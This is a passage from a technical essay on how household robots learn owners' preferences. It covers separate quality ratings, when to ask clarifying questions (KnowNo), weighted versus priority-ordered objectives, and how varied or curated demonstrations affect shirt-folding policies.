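Annotators judging the shorts-folding robot at first looked mostly at whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot could fold reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and to the alignment of the finished shorts. A developer who wrote a single standard at the start could easily have left out wrinkles and alignment, because nobody has a reason to think about them until the robot can fold.

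Separate labels were also about 1.85 times as fast to collect as overall labels, which the team rounds to 50% less time per label. They are faster because people watch each pair of videos once and answer several questions about it. Labeling a pair still takes longer in total, since at that rate five separate labels would take about 2.7 times as long as one overall label. The extra time seems worthwhile, given how poorly the robot did with overall labels.

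### Agreement on the separate qualities

Ana and Ben agreed on every separate question because the example uses easy ones. Torne and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed, and research outside robotics gives reason to be cautious about expecting such agreement.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and chose an overall favourite from each pair. Any two students picked the same favourite 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement on the separate qualities ranged from 52% for narrative complexity to 59% for empathy. The students weighed the qualities differently, as Ana and Ben do with speed and neatness, but they also disagreed about which story had more of each quality.

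Folds are probably easier to judge than stories. The stories in each pair were close in quality, and the students could not rate them as equal. We can time two folds to see which was faster, but we have no comparable way to measure empathy. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts who judged medical answers in finer detail agreed more about correctness (a score of about 0.9 instead of 0.74) but much less about relevance (about 0.3 instead of 0.71). Splitting a judgement into smaller ones seems to help when each smaller question has a fairly definite answer.

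In the table-setting task, whether the robot dropped a plate is definite, but "formality" depends on custom. The team ranked a small plate to the left of the main plate as the most formal, one on top of it as less formal, and one to the right as the least formal. This rule lets annotators agree, and over several rounds of training the robot's formality errors fell to zero. But someone brought up with a different custom could ask this robot for a formal table and get one that looks wrong to them. They would then disagree with one of the table's scored qualities rather than with the table as a whole, which is at least a smaller problem to fix.

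### Choosing the target scores

A person still has to choose which scores to request. With ten dimensions for a pair of shorts and three levels for each, there are 59,049 possible settings. The obvious default is to request a high score on every dimension, but the recorded rollouts may not include one that was excellent in every respect, in which case the policy would have to extrapolate. Torne and colleagues list automatic selection of the scores as future work.

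An owner would rather talk to the robot than set ten numbers. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn requests about how loosely or tightly to fold a T-shirt into a target value. The robot arm held one shoulder of the shirt, a person held the other, and they folded it together. From 15 demonstrations, the system learned to represent tightness as a single number, scaled so that equal steps changed the robot's movement by roughly equal amounts. The language model was given only the current value, the range and a description of each end. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, the robot loosened it step by step. When a policy took the same words directly as input, its behavior soon stopped changing.

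Robledo and colleagues prompted the language model to move a value by 10 to 20% of its range for "slightly" and 30 to 40% for "much", so they partly decided what those words meant. They also used generated requests instead of real users, and their method handles one dimension at a time. A request like "Tighter, but don't take all day" would require adjusting two numbers and deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

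### Adding a quality later

The reward model accepts any name for a dimension, but the policy responds only to the ten dimensions it was trained on. An owner who starts to care whether the sleeves lie inside the bundle cannot add that as an eleventh. The developers would have to score the old recordings on it and retrain the policy.

Sleeve position also differs from speed in that neither extreme is better than the other. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats such choices as named styles, so "grasp low" and "grasp high" are each correct when the user requests them. Freeform Preference Learning can also represent a style if each option has its own dimension, as in the cube policy, which had one score for each bowl.

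Hong and colleagues found that control over these styles is easy to lose. In simulation, they trained a policy to follow style requests on several tasks and then moved it to a new one. Before any further training, it followed requests about where to place an object 80% of the time and how high to grasp it 88% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations of the new task, which contained both styles but no labels. Afterward it followed placement requests 52% of the time and grasp-height requests 50% of the time, no better than chance with two options. Its success rate at grasping rose, however, so a laundry-robot company that updates its model every week could remove its customers' settings this way without noticing.

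To fix this, they trained the model to recognise styles as well as perform them. The model then labelled the new demonstrations, and fine-tuning with those labels kept the two figures at 83% and 90%. In a separate test, the robot followed two simultaneous requests in 94% of rollouts. However, the list of styles stays fixed and the new demonstrations have to contain each style, so the method helps a company extend "gentle" from plates to glasses but not add a style nobody has recorded.

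### When one quality costs another

Asking for more of one quality can reduce another, or make the robot fail at the task. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly selected the rollouts that best matched a preference and trained the policy towards them. In simulation, this made the robot about 25 to 38% faster on three tasks, but the most aggressive changes in speed and path cut its success rate by 20 to 30%. When a real arm put a cube on a plate, its average time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds while its success rate mostly stayed above 90%. A robot that folds shorts may be less able to speed up without failing, and an owner who turns up the speed should be able to find out how that affects the success rate.

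A change in one setting can also disturb qualities the user didn't mention. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), using simulated humanoids whose walk had five adjustable qualities, including energy use, arm swing and smoothness. The user gives each quality a weight, and the weights add up to one. The team compared ways of combining the qualities during training. One method adds up the weighted rewards at the start. Another calculates how much better or worse than expected a movement went on each quality, then adds up those advantages.

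| Effect in the first simulator | Rewards combined early | Advantages combined later |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the requested quality per unit of weight | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Average change in each of the others | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Score on the walking task itself | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Combining late gave more precise control, but the robot responded only half as strongly and walked less well. The differences were much smaller in a second simulator, and the team concludes that no method is best everywhere. Some of the disturbance is unavoidable in this design, because raising one weight means lowering the rest. Target scores like those in Freeform Preference Learning do not have to sum to a fixed total, but Torne and colleagues did not measure whether asking for speed changed how well the shorts were aligned.

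### Weighted sums and strict priorities

A simpler way to use separate scores is to add them up with fixed weights:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r(\tau \mid l_k)$$

Suppose rollout A scores 2 for speed and 0 for neatness, and rollout B the reverse. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for neatness, A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.8, so a policy trained on the weighted sum learns to fold like A. If Ben prefers B, the developers have to change the weights and train another policy. The weights are visible, unlike the trade-offs inside an overall rating, but someone other than Ben still chooses them.

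Torne and colleagues argue against a weighted sum for two reasons. A policy can more easily exploit a single combined score by earning a high total in a way that nobody intended. For instance, a robot could make up for a badly wrinkled fold by working extremely fast. Separate scores also let the policy combine behaviours and let the user redirect it without retraining.

Their experiments support the second reason better than the first. In the simulation with the bread and the can, a policy trained on the average of the separate scores succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for Freeform Preference Learning. However, that policy also used a different training method, which gave more weight to good rollouts instead of putting scores in the input. A policy trained on overall preferences, which also give a single score, reached 79% with the same training method as Freeform Preference Learning.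 Most of the gap may therefore come from the training method. Testing a policy that received the average score as an input would have been a cleaner comparison.

The weights in a weighted sum can also be set at run time, as they were for Huang and colleagues' humanoids. In *PCHC* (2026), another study of humanoid control, a single policy that received its weights this way did about as well as policies trained separately for particular weights. With such a policy, an owner could change the balance between speed and neatness without retraining the robot, which removes much of the practical objection to adding up the scores.

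How to weigh one quality against another remains a problem. Suppose a table-setting robot gains 1 point for every 10 seconds it saves and loses 3 points if it drops a plate. If rushing a table for two saves 10 seconds, the point gained doesn't make up for a dropped plate. On a table for eight, rushing might save 40 seconds, and the 4 points gained would outweigh a dropped plate, a tradeoff the owner never agreed to.

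Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, rank preferences in a strict order of priority instead of setting an exchange rate between them. Their method adjusts the movements that a trained diffusion or flow policy proposes while the robot is running. It pushes each proposed movement towards the lower-priority preference, and corrects the push wherever it would worsen the higher-priority one. The robot then discards the candidate movements that do worst on the first priority, chooses among the rest by the second, and so on.

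They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to avoid kerbs it couldn't climb and, if possible, stay off lawns. With their method, the robot completed 56 of 60 deliveries on average and drove 2.6 metres on grass per delivery. With the best weighted sums, it completed about 51 and drove more than 6 metres on grass per delivery. Long routes cross much more lawn than short ones, so a weight that kept the two priorities in the right order on one route could fail on another.

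On short tasks with a robot arm, a well-chosen weight did just as well as the strict order but was harder to find. In a test where the arm moved between obstacles, the strict order succeeded every time at settings from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tried. It is also easier for an owner to say "don't break anything, then be neat, then be quick" than to give a set of weights or ten target scores.

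A strict order can also make a robot less efficient. The delivery robot drove about 9 metres further per trip, and a robot that always puts neatness above speed could spend minutes on a wrinkle nobody would notice. Jia and How partly avoid this by treating candidates as tied when they differ by less than a set tolerance. For a folding robot, that tolerance would determine how small a wrinkle has to be before speed counts, and Ana and Ben would probably set it differently.

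## Asking people, and what their answers and demonstrations reveal

If the robot asked Ana and Ben, each could tell it how small a wrinkle has to be before speed matters. Supporters of the fifth view want a robot to ask whenever it can't tell which of several acceptable results its owner wants.

### When a question costs less than a mistake

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds of Ana's time, refolding a shirt takes her 30 seconds, and there is a 40% chance that she will refold whatever the robot guesses. Guessing then costs her 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds on average, so asking is slightly cheaper. If her answer also settles the next 20 shirts, guessing the same way each time costs 240 seconds against the same 10. In general, asking pays when

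$$c_{\text{ask}} < n \, p \, c_{\text{redo}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items the answer settles, $p$ is the chance that the owner will mind the robot's guess, and the two costs are in seconds. The case is stronger still when the mistake is hard to undo, such as a crease ironed into a shirt. It fails when the owner is indifferent, because $p$ is then zero.

Answering a question also takes the owner far less time than recording a new fold, which can take an hour or more. People already ask each other for clarification. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites research that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation but 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another.

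### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

A robot needs a rule for when it is uncertain enough to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed an influential one, KnowNo, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
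2. The language model picks the best option. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The software drops every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from past cases in which someone has marked the correct option. Suppose there are $N$ such cases and the robot may fail in a share $\epsilon$ of new ones. The software ranks the probabilities that the model gave to the correct options, from lowest to highest, and uses the $k$th lowest as the threshold, where

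$$k = N + 1 - \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 cases and a success target of 85%, $k$ is 401 − 341 = 60. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that its correct option falls below the threshold is therefore at most 60 in 401, or just under 15%. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

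Suppose the 60th lowest probability is 0.22, and the robot is considering three ways to fold a towel.

| Option | "Fold the towel" | "Fold the towel for the narrow shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| In thirds | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| In halves | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Rolled | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Not listed | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Options that stay | thirds, halves | thirds |
| What the robot does | asks "Thirds or halves?" | folds in thirds |

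An owner who wants 95% success has to accept more questions from the robot. The threshold becomes the 20th lowest probability. If that is 0.08, rolling stays on the list for the first instruction too.

Setting a table takes several steps, and each one adds a chance of error. If each step of a four-step plan had an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole plan would be right only 52% of the time. KnowNo ranks each past task by the correct step in which the model had the least confidence, so that its success target applies to the whole task.

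### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over new cases that resemble the past ones. A set of 400 cases could be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues made the threshold strict enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of such sets. For an 85% target, this means using roughly the 44th lowest probability instead of the 60th.

A robot can meet its target on average and still fail some people every time. If 10% of households roll their towels, and the model always gives rolling a probability of 0.10, the robot never offers rolling. It can still meet the 85% target because it fails only those households.

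A preference missing from the list causes a similar problem. Suppose Ben folds his towels in quarters. The right answer is "not listed", but it has a probability of only 0.05, so the software drops it and the robot asks "Thirds or halves?" Ren and colleagues assume that Ben would stop the robot, which counts as one of the permitted failures. A real owner might instead pick the option closer to his usual fold. Ben could describe his fold if "not listed" stayed in the set, but the model would have to give that option a higher probability.

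The guarantee also doesn't cover preferences that aren't among the options. If Ana wants her towels folded in thirds with the edges tucked inside, "thirds" counts as correct even if she then refolds every towel.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers faithfully. The second assumption did not always hold in their kitchen tests, where a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

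To meet the guarantee in those tests, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. Without any help, its task success fell to 51%. In a separate test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. It completed 74% of the trials with help and 38% without, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials.

KnowNo can ask fewer questions when owners are easy to please. If several options were acceptable in a past case, the software records the probability of the most likely of them. This raises the threshold, so fewer options pass it in new cases. But every household gets the same threshold, so the robot can't adjust to whether an owner is easy-going or fussy.

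### How often a household robot should ask

KnowNo responds to the model's uncertainty regardless of its source, but Ivanova and colleagues argue that the source should matter. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear and an ambiguous version, and sorted the ambiguous ones into preferences (42%), common sense (42.5%) and safety (15.5%). In their view, a robot should always ask about preferences, such as which of two mugs to use for coffee. It should seldom ask about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad, since anyone who wants them unwashed can be expected to mention it. They consider obvious questions more acceptable when they concern safety.

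KnowNo and two related methods struggled with this collection. The team suspects that a language model's probabilities are a poor measure of its uncertainty, though the newest models it tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3. Poor probabilities lead KnowNo to ask more questions, although its guarantee still holds. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

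Always asking about preferences only makes sense at a first meeting, and Ivanova and colleagues deliberately left out earlier conversations. If Ana's household washes 20 T-shirts a week, a robot that asked a question about 67% of them would ask 13 questions, nearly all of which she had answered on the first day. Storing her answers would spare her more questions than a better threshold would.

People also differ in when they want a robot to ask them questions. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home while teaching a robot about their belongings. Each person tried three arrangements: deciding for themselves what to teach, answering the robot's questions afterwards, and answering questions during the task through smart glasses that showed the robot what they were handling. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three. People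 found it easier to keep track of what the robot still had to learn when it asked the questions, and they had less need to recall what they had been doing when it asked during the task. Eleven of the 18 ranked questions during the task first, compared with about six expected by chance, though some felt interrupted and others preferred to wait until they had finished.

The wording and the choice of options can also make a question easier to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that people always answer correctly and for ignoring how hard its questions are. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model scores the outcomes of the robot's available behaviours against the instruction. If several behaviours fit, the model writes one short question that presents them. This makes the robot less likely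 to offer Ana a fold it cannot make.

### When the answer is "I don't know"

Asking a question helps only if the robot can use the answer. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* describes a system that could ask up to three rounds of questions before planning. A second language model played the user and replied "don't know" when the prepared answers did not cover a question. In one case, the system reasonably asked which of two keyboards the instruction referred to. After three rounds without a useful answer, the planner picked one arbitrarily.

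This happened in 5 of the 12 lowest-scoring cases that the researchers inspected. In another, the system declared the task impossible because it could not determine which of two objects the user meant. The researchers regard the arbitrary guesses largely as an artefact of the simulated user, since a real person could always answer such a question. People can answer such questions about keyboards, but an owner who has never thought about towels may not know how she wants them folded. In that case the robot should at least tell her that it is guessing.

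### What people mean by their commands

People often put more into an answer or a command than they mean. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents a web interface that helps people reduce a command to what they care about. The person first describes a task in ordinary words and then lists the steps. The software removes steps the robot could work out for itself, such as walking to a cupboard before taking something from it, and the person can put them back. For each remaining step, the person says whether the action itself matters or only its result. Finally, they indicate which steps have to happen in a particular order.

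Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people, who directed an imaginary robot in a hospital. About half had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and the rest chose their own tasks. The software cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5 for the set task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for the tasks people chose. The shorter lists were also more robust when the researchers moved the objects. For the set task, the robot would then have needed 18 steps to follow the fully reduced lists, compared with 25 for the originals.

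Of the participants who chose their own task, 40% restored at least one step the software had removed, and 30% removed a step it had kept. Software alone therefore can't reliably tell a redundant step from one the person cares about. One participant said "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". An owner who lists "smooth the shirt" before every fold might also care about the procedure, or might only doubt that the robot would smooth the shirt without being told.

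Words about order were also unreliable. Among the 30 people with complete data who chose their own task, 22 used words such as "then" or "and". Only 13 of those 22 used at least one such word in a way that matched the order, or the freedom of order, that they later specified. So "lay the plates, then the glasses" may be an instruction about order, or just the order in which the person thought of the objects.

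The assigned task had no required order, but one participant decided that the patient's medicine should come before the doctor's file. Giving a command may have prompted that person to form a preference, so it is harder to assume that the interface revealed an intent they already had. The hospital tasks also involved deliveries and no handling of cloth or tableware, so the study provides little evidence about how people want a robot to handle objects.

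### People do not demonstrate the motion they want

Showing a robot what to do avoids having to put a preference into words, but people may not demonstrate the motion they prefer. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026), with a fourth colleague at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, tested whether they do. A press release from their publisher, ELSP, titled *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, describes the procedure. A person demonstrated a short household task to a robot arm, such as placing a dish in a dishwasher. The robot repeated the task over several rounds, adjusting its motion as it learned what the person liked. The person then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot began with the preference it had already learned.

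The robot drew its versions of each motion from a Pareto front, the set of motions that cannot improve on one quality without getting worse on another. A first study gave 10 people a limited choice of these motions to check that the front and the chosen qualities suited the purpose. In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the possible motions for several tasks.

Preferences differed between people and between tasks, especially in how smooth the motion should be. The team found no overall preference for human-like motion. It concluded that "users do not perform demonstrations according to their preferences" and that people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they moved themselves.

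A policy that copied Ana's demonstrations perfectly would therefore copy jerks that she would dislike in a robot. But the study covered only motion in short tasks with a single arm. It did not test whether people demonstrate the wrong end state, and someone who folds a shirt in thirds by hand probably wants the robot to do the same. Twenty people are also too few to show how common the exceptions are.

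*The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) found that every group it compared clearly preferred smooth movement to nervous movement. People up to 30 slightly preferred fast movement, while older people slightly preferred slow. A company could reasonably ship a robot that moves smoothly by default and let the owner choose the speed.

The equipment may cause part of the mismatch. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), people who guided the arm by hand found this intuitive and could express every motion. A joystick suited large movements but made precise orientation awkward. People using hand gestures reported tracking failures and unintended vertical movement, which lengthened their demonstrations. A policy trained on such recordings would also learn the errors caused by the controls.

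Skill is another possible cause. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) tried to separate how well people steered a robot from what they wanted it to do. The routes it inferred were generally shorter than the ones people had shown and changed direction less often. It inferred that one person who kept leaving the marked roads did not care about roads at all. That may be right, but a clumsy driver who cares about roads could leave a similar track. Similarly, recordings of a wrinkled fold may not be enough to tell whether the demonstrator tolerates wrinkles or can't avoid them with two robot arms.

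### What each channel conveys and loses

| Channel | What it conveys well | What it loses | Demand on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Choices that have names, exceptions, reasons, and "I don't mind" | Exact movements, habits too familiar to mention, and whether "then" means an order | Seconds per question, but the questions can pile up |
| Demonstrations | The exact fold, the order of steps, and steps the owner would not think to mention | Which details matter, and the motion the owner would like from a robot | Recording, resetting the cloth and learning the controls |
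| Comparisons | Qualities that people recognise but cannot produce, such as very smooth motion | The reason for the choice, unless people judge each quality separately, and anything that neither option shows | Watching two attempts for each answer |
| Corrections | A particular fault, at the moment it happens | How much further to go, and faults that nobody sees | Little effort each time, but someone has to be watching |

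A comparison between two options can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Finding one favourite among the sixteen T-shirt bundles therefore takes at least four comparisons, even if the robot picks the pairs perfectly and the owner answers consistently. Four short questions about body, sleeves, collar and size would also identify the favourite, without the owner having to watch anything. Comparisons are more useful for manner, where people struggle to describe or demonstrate what they want.

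The options a robot shows its owner affect how the owner experiences the process. Dennler (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, explains that options chosen to teach the robot as much as possible are easy to tell apart but may all be poor. An owner choosing between a loose heap and a bundle squeezed into a ball may conclude that the robot isn't learning. If the robot shows only its best candidates, they may look almost identical. Dennler's method searches near the best motions found so far and picks ones that the person can still tell apart. In both domains he tested, it learned preferences effectively while the motions improved.

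If Ana does not correct a fold, she may be satisfied, too busy, or planning to redo it later. A robot that treats her silence as approval may become more confident in a fold she dislikes.

Demonstrations, questions, comparisons and corrections have different enough weaknesses that one can make up for another. Ana could demonstrate her fold once, and the robot could ask whether it matters that she started with the left sleeve. It could then let her compare two speeds, and she could correct any remaining faults.

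### When the person has no settled preference

None of these methods can reveal a preference that a person does not have. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2025) point out in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* that preferences can also change and may depend on context. KnowNo requires the person to choose from the list, so the robot receives the same answer, "thirds", whether the person is indifferent or has a firm preference.

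Adding "either is fine" and "I'm not sure" to the options would be a small change that distinguishes indifference from uncertainty. If Ana isn't sure, the robot can let her choose between two folded towels, treat her choice as provisional, and ask once more after she has lived with it for a few weeks.

A person's answer can change for several reasons. If Ana, asked how to fold her shirts, says "thirds" in March and "halves" in May, she may have changed her mind, she may never have cared, or she may have been thinking of T-shirts the first time and woven shirts the second. The robot could test the last explanation with one follow-up question about the fabric. If the fabric makes no difference, the robot should probably keep the quicker fold and ask again only if she starts refolding her shirts.

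## Do different folding methods in the training data hurt or help?

Besides a record of Ana's preference for shirts folded in half, a robot needs a policy that can fold them that way. Whether it has one depends on the demonstrations used to train it, and demonstrators rarely all fold the same way. Developers who want one standard fold remove the variation as noise before training, while those who want an adjustable robot keep the varied recordings and label them because the differences are useful information.

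Both uniform and varied demonstrations have produced good laundry robots. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that folded T-shirts well only after the company switched to a smaller, more uniform set of demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that varied and even flawed recordings improved the model once each recording was labeled.

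### Why a policy may reach for the centre

The averaging problem from the first section follows from the arithmetic of squared error. Suppose half the demonstrators grasp a shirt 10 cm to the left of its centre and half grasp it 10 cm to the right. If a policy always outputs a single position $x$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-10)^2 = x^2 + 100$$

The error is lowest at the centre, $x = 0$, and doubles to 200 at either of the demonstrated positions. But the average is sometimes useless, as when *ODE Policy* (2026) tests policies on a simulated wall with four gaps and a policy that averages the demonstrated routes hits the wall.

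A diffusion policy can keep both grasps because the noise it starts from determines which one it reaches. Suppose the current noisy position is $y$ and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of $s$, both in centimetres. The best guess at the original grasp is then

$$\hat{x} = 10 \tanh\!\left(\frac{10\,y}{s^2}\right)$$

With $y = 2$ and a lot of noise ($s = 20$), the guess is 0.5 cm, nearly the centre. With less noise ($s = 5$), the same $y$ gives 6.6 cm, and the guess moves towards the right-hand grasp as the noise shrinks further. A starting point on the other side would lead to the left-hand grasp. Flow policies work in a similar way.

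### Policies that settle on one method

In practice, policies often fail to learn this split. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, which a robot can do equally well clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained both directions in equal numbers, but each policy mostly turned the block one way, in 97.6% of rollouts on average. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 rollouts, and the more common direction differed between policies.

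The team also calculated the ideal refinement steps directly from the demonstrations, which produced both directions about equally often. The trained policies responded only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal steps did to the noise differences that should have separated the directions. Standard training pairs each movement with random noise, which makes the separation hard to learn. When the team instead matched movements with similar noise, the share of rollouts in the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%. On a real humanoid robot, the change made the policy use both arms equally often, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on another.

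A company that trains a robot on equal numbers of examples of folding in halves and in thirds could therefore get one that nearly always folds in thirds. After retraining, the robot might switch to halves, and the change might not show up in its success rate.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) found similar behaviour in flow policies. For the same situation, a policy's proposed movements formed a single cluster, even where two routes were equally good. Averaging 64 proposals lowered success only from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool. Averaging two separate routes should have done much more damage. The paper also compared flow policies with ones trained to minimise squared error, using the same network designs on 28 benchmarks. The flow policies were clearly better on only a few high-precision tasks. Averaging between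 methods is a risk, but it seems less common than the simple example suggests.

### Too few examples of each method

The amount of data helps explain why policies settle on one method. Two recordings almost never contain identical camera images, so each image appears with only one action. A policy can fit such data either by learning that several actions are acceptable or by memorising which action goes with each image.

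*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task with four equally good kinds of action. With 1,000 examples, each from a different situation, the policy memorised one action per situation. With 100,000 examples, it used all four kinds about as evenly as the demonstrator. It also did so with 1,000 examples when they came from only ten situations, with 100 actions for each. Operators could approximate this by folding a flat shirt in several ways from the same starting position, but they can't recreate a crumpled shirt's starting position exactly.

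Memorising can also make a robot hesitate. If the camera view changes slightly, the most similar recording may come from an operator who used a different method. Suppose a robot chooses a one-second movement 40 times during a fold, and each choice after the first has a 2% chance of switching methods. The chance of at least one switch is $1 - 0.98^{39}$, or about 55%. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy also has to keep to one strategy while it generates movements.

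The state of the cloth can help the robot stay consistent. Once the robot has made the first fold of a shirt at 20 cm, the camera image shows that the shirt is being folded in thirds. It is much harder to tell from a crumpled heap which method the robot was using a moment ago.

### Hugging Face's full set of demonstrations

Hugging Face recorded 5,688 demonstrations, totaling about 131 hours, at eight stations with two robot arms each. Operators folded more than 25 different T-shirts. The team then fine-tuned π0 and π0.5, two of Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models.

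Each experiment had 20 rollouts, ten starting from a flat shirt and ten from a crumpled one. The team filmed the rollouts and scored the videos.

| Step | Points, flat shirt | Points, crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out the shirt | – | 50 |
| Four folds | 10 each | 10 each |
| Rotate the bundle | 10 | – |
| Rotate the bundle and put it aside | – | 10 |
| Maximum per rollout | 50 | 100 |

An experiment could score at most 1,500 points. Hugging Face also recorded whether each rollout succeeded, how long the successful ones took, and how good their folds looked on a scale from 1 to 5.

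Six policies trained on the full set each failed all ten trials on crumpled shirts. A policy with a true success rate of up to about 26% could plausibly fail ten times in a row, but 60 failures across six policies are hard to attribute to chance. Most of these policies got stuck while trying to spread out the shirt. The team noticed that the policies moved indecisively and suspected that the operators' different grip points and spreading techniques were the cause.

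### The curated set

Hugging Face then selected the best recordings and added new ones in which operators used similar grip points, sequences and timing. The team used the resulting 1,200 demonstrations, about 30 hours in total, to train earlier policies further.

Some experiments also used relative actions and reward weighting. With relative actions, the policy outputs offsets from the arm's current position instead of absolute positions. With reward weighting, a reward model tracks progress, as in SARM2, and training gives full weight to movements followed by clear progress, less to slower ones, and none to movements that set the task back.

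| Experiment | Training data | Added techniques | Flat | Crumpled | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (π0) | Full set | None | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 1.2 (π0.5) | Full set | None | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.3 (π0.5) | Full set | Relative actions | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| 1.7 (π0.5) | Full set | Both | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 2.1 (from 1.3) | Curated set | None | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 2.2 (from 1.3) | Curated set | Both | 100% | 50% | 75% |
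| 2.5 (from 1.7) | Curated set | Both | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The best policy took about 41 seconds to fold a flat shirt and 96 seconds to spread out, fold and put aside a crumpled one. Policies trained on the curated data folded two to three times as fast as the earlier ones, and only they received average appearance ratings above 3.

### Was the data the main lever?

Hugging Face concludes that clean, consistent data made the biggest difference. It attributes a gain of 50 percentage points to the curated set and gains of 5 to 20 points to changes in the training method. The 50-point gain is the difference between experiments 1.7 and 2.5. Both used relative actions and reward weighting, so those techniques alone cannot explain it.

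But the curated set did little without these techniques. In experiment 2.1, it raised overall success only from 35% to 40%, or by one rollout in 20. With both, the same data and starting policy reached 75%. Part of this gap may come from a change in action format, since experiment 2.1 started from a policy trained on relative actions but apparently went back to absolute ones. Even so, the results suggest that good data and a good training method depend on each other, and that Hugging Face gives the data too much credit.

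The curated recordings were also better, not just more uniform, partly because the team had picked the best ones. Operators improve with practice, and Hugging Face describes early recordings as slow and full of failed attempts. The team did not test a uniform set of average quality or an excellent set with many folding methods. It also gave the later policies 100,000 additional training steps but did not test the same additional training on the full set.

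The best policy was also trained on the full set before the curated one. Training on 1,200 uniform demonstrations from the start might have worked better, or it might have left the robot less able to handle unfamiliar shirts. The evidence therefore supports finishing with uniform data more than it supports discarding the varied data.

The Hugging Face team expects that a model with unlimited data for each method could probably learn them all, but says its dataset had too few examples of each. For example, if the operators differed on six independent two-way choices, such as where to grip a crumpled shirt and which side to fold first, there would be 64 combinations, with about 89 recordings of each in the full set.

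### Removing only the differences in speed

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that developers should keep differences between demonstrators in the path the robot takes but remove differences in speed. Their method predicts the usual speed for each situation, then slows down or speeds up the recorded movements to match. Using it throughout training raised the average score on four tasks from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1, about the same gain as using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training. The score for folding shorts rose from 0.30 to 0.37.

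This helps when speed reflects only an operator's habits. But it removes the examples a robot would need to fold quickly or slowly on request, which Freeform Preference Learning allows. Physical Intelligence instead keeps differences in speed and gives the model information about them.

### How π0.7 labels its recordings

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on good demonstrations, poor ones, failures and the rollouts of earlier models, including attempts recorded during RECAP training. They added three kinds of label to the text the model receives:

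- **Speed:** the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, a label of 2,000 covers recordings of about 35 to 45 seconds.
- **Quality:** a score from 1 to 5.
- **Mistakes:** whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the recording, such as missing a grasp.

Human annotators scored quality and marked mistakes. During training, the developers left out some of these labels at random so that the model could also work without them. In use, the robot always receives labels specifying a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast target speed, so it can learn from clumsy folds without imitating them.

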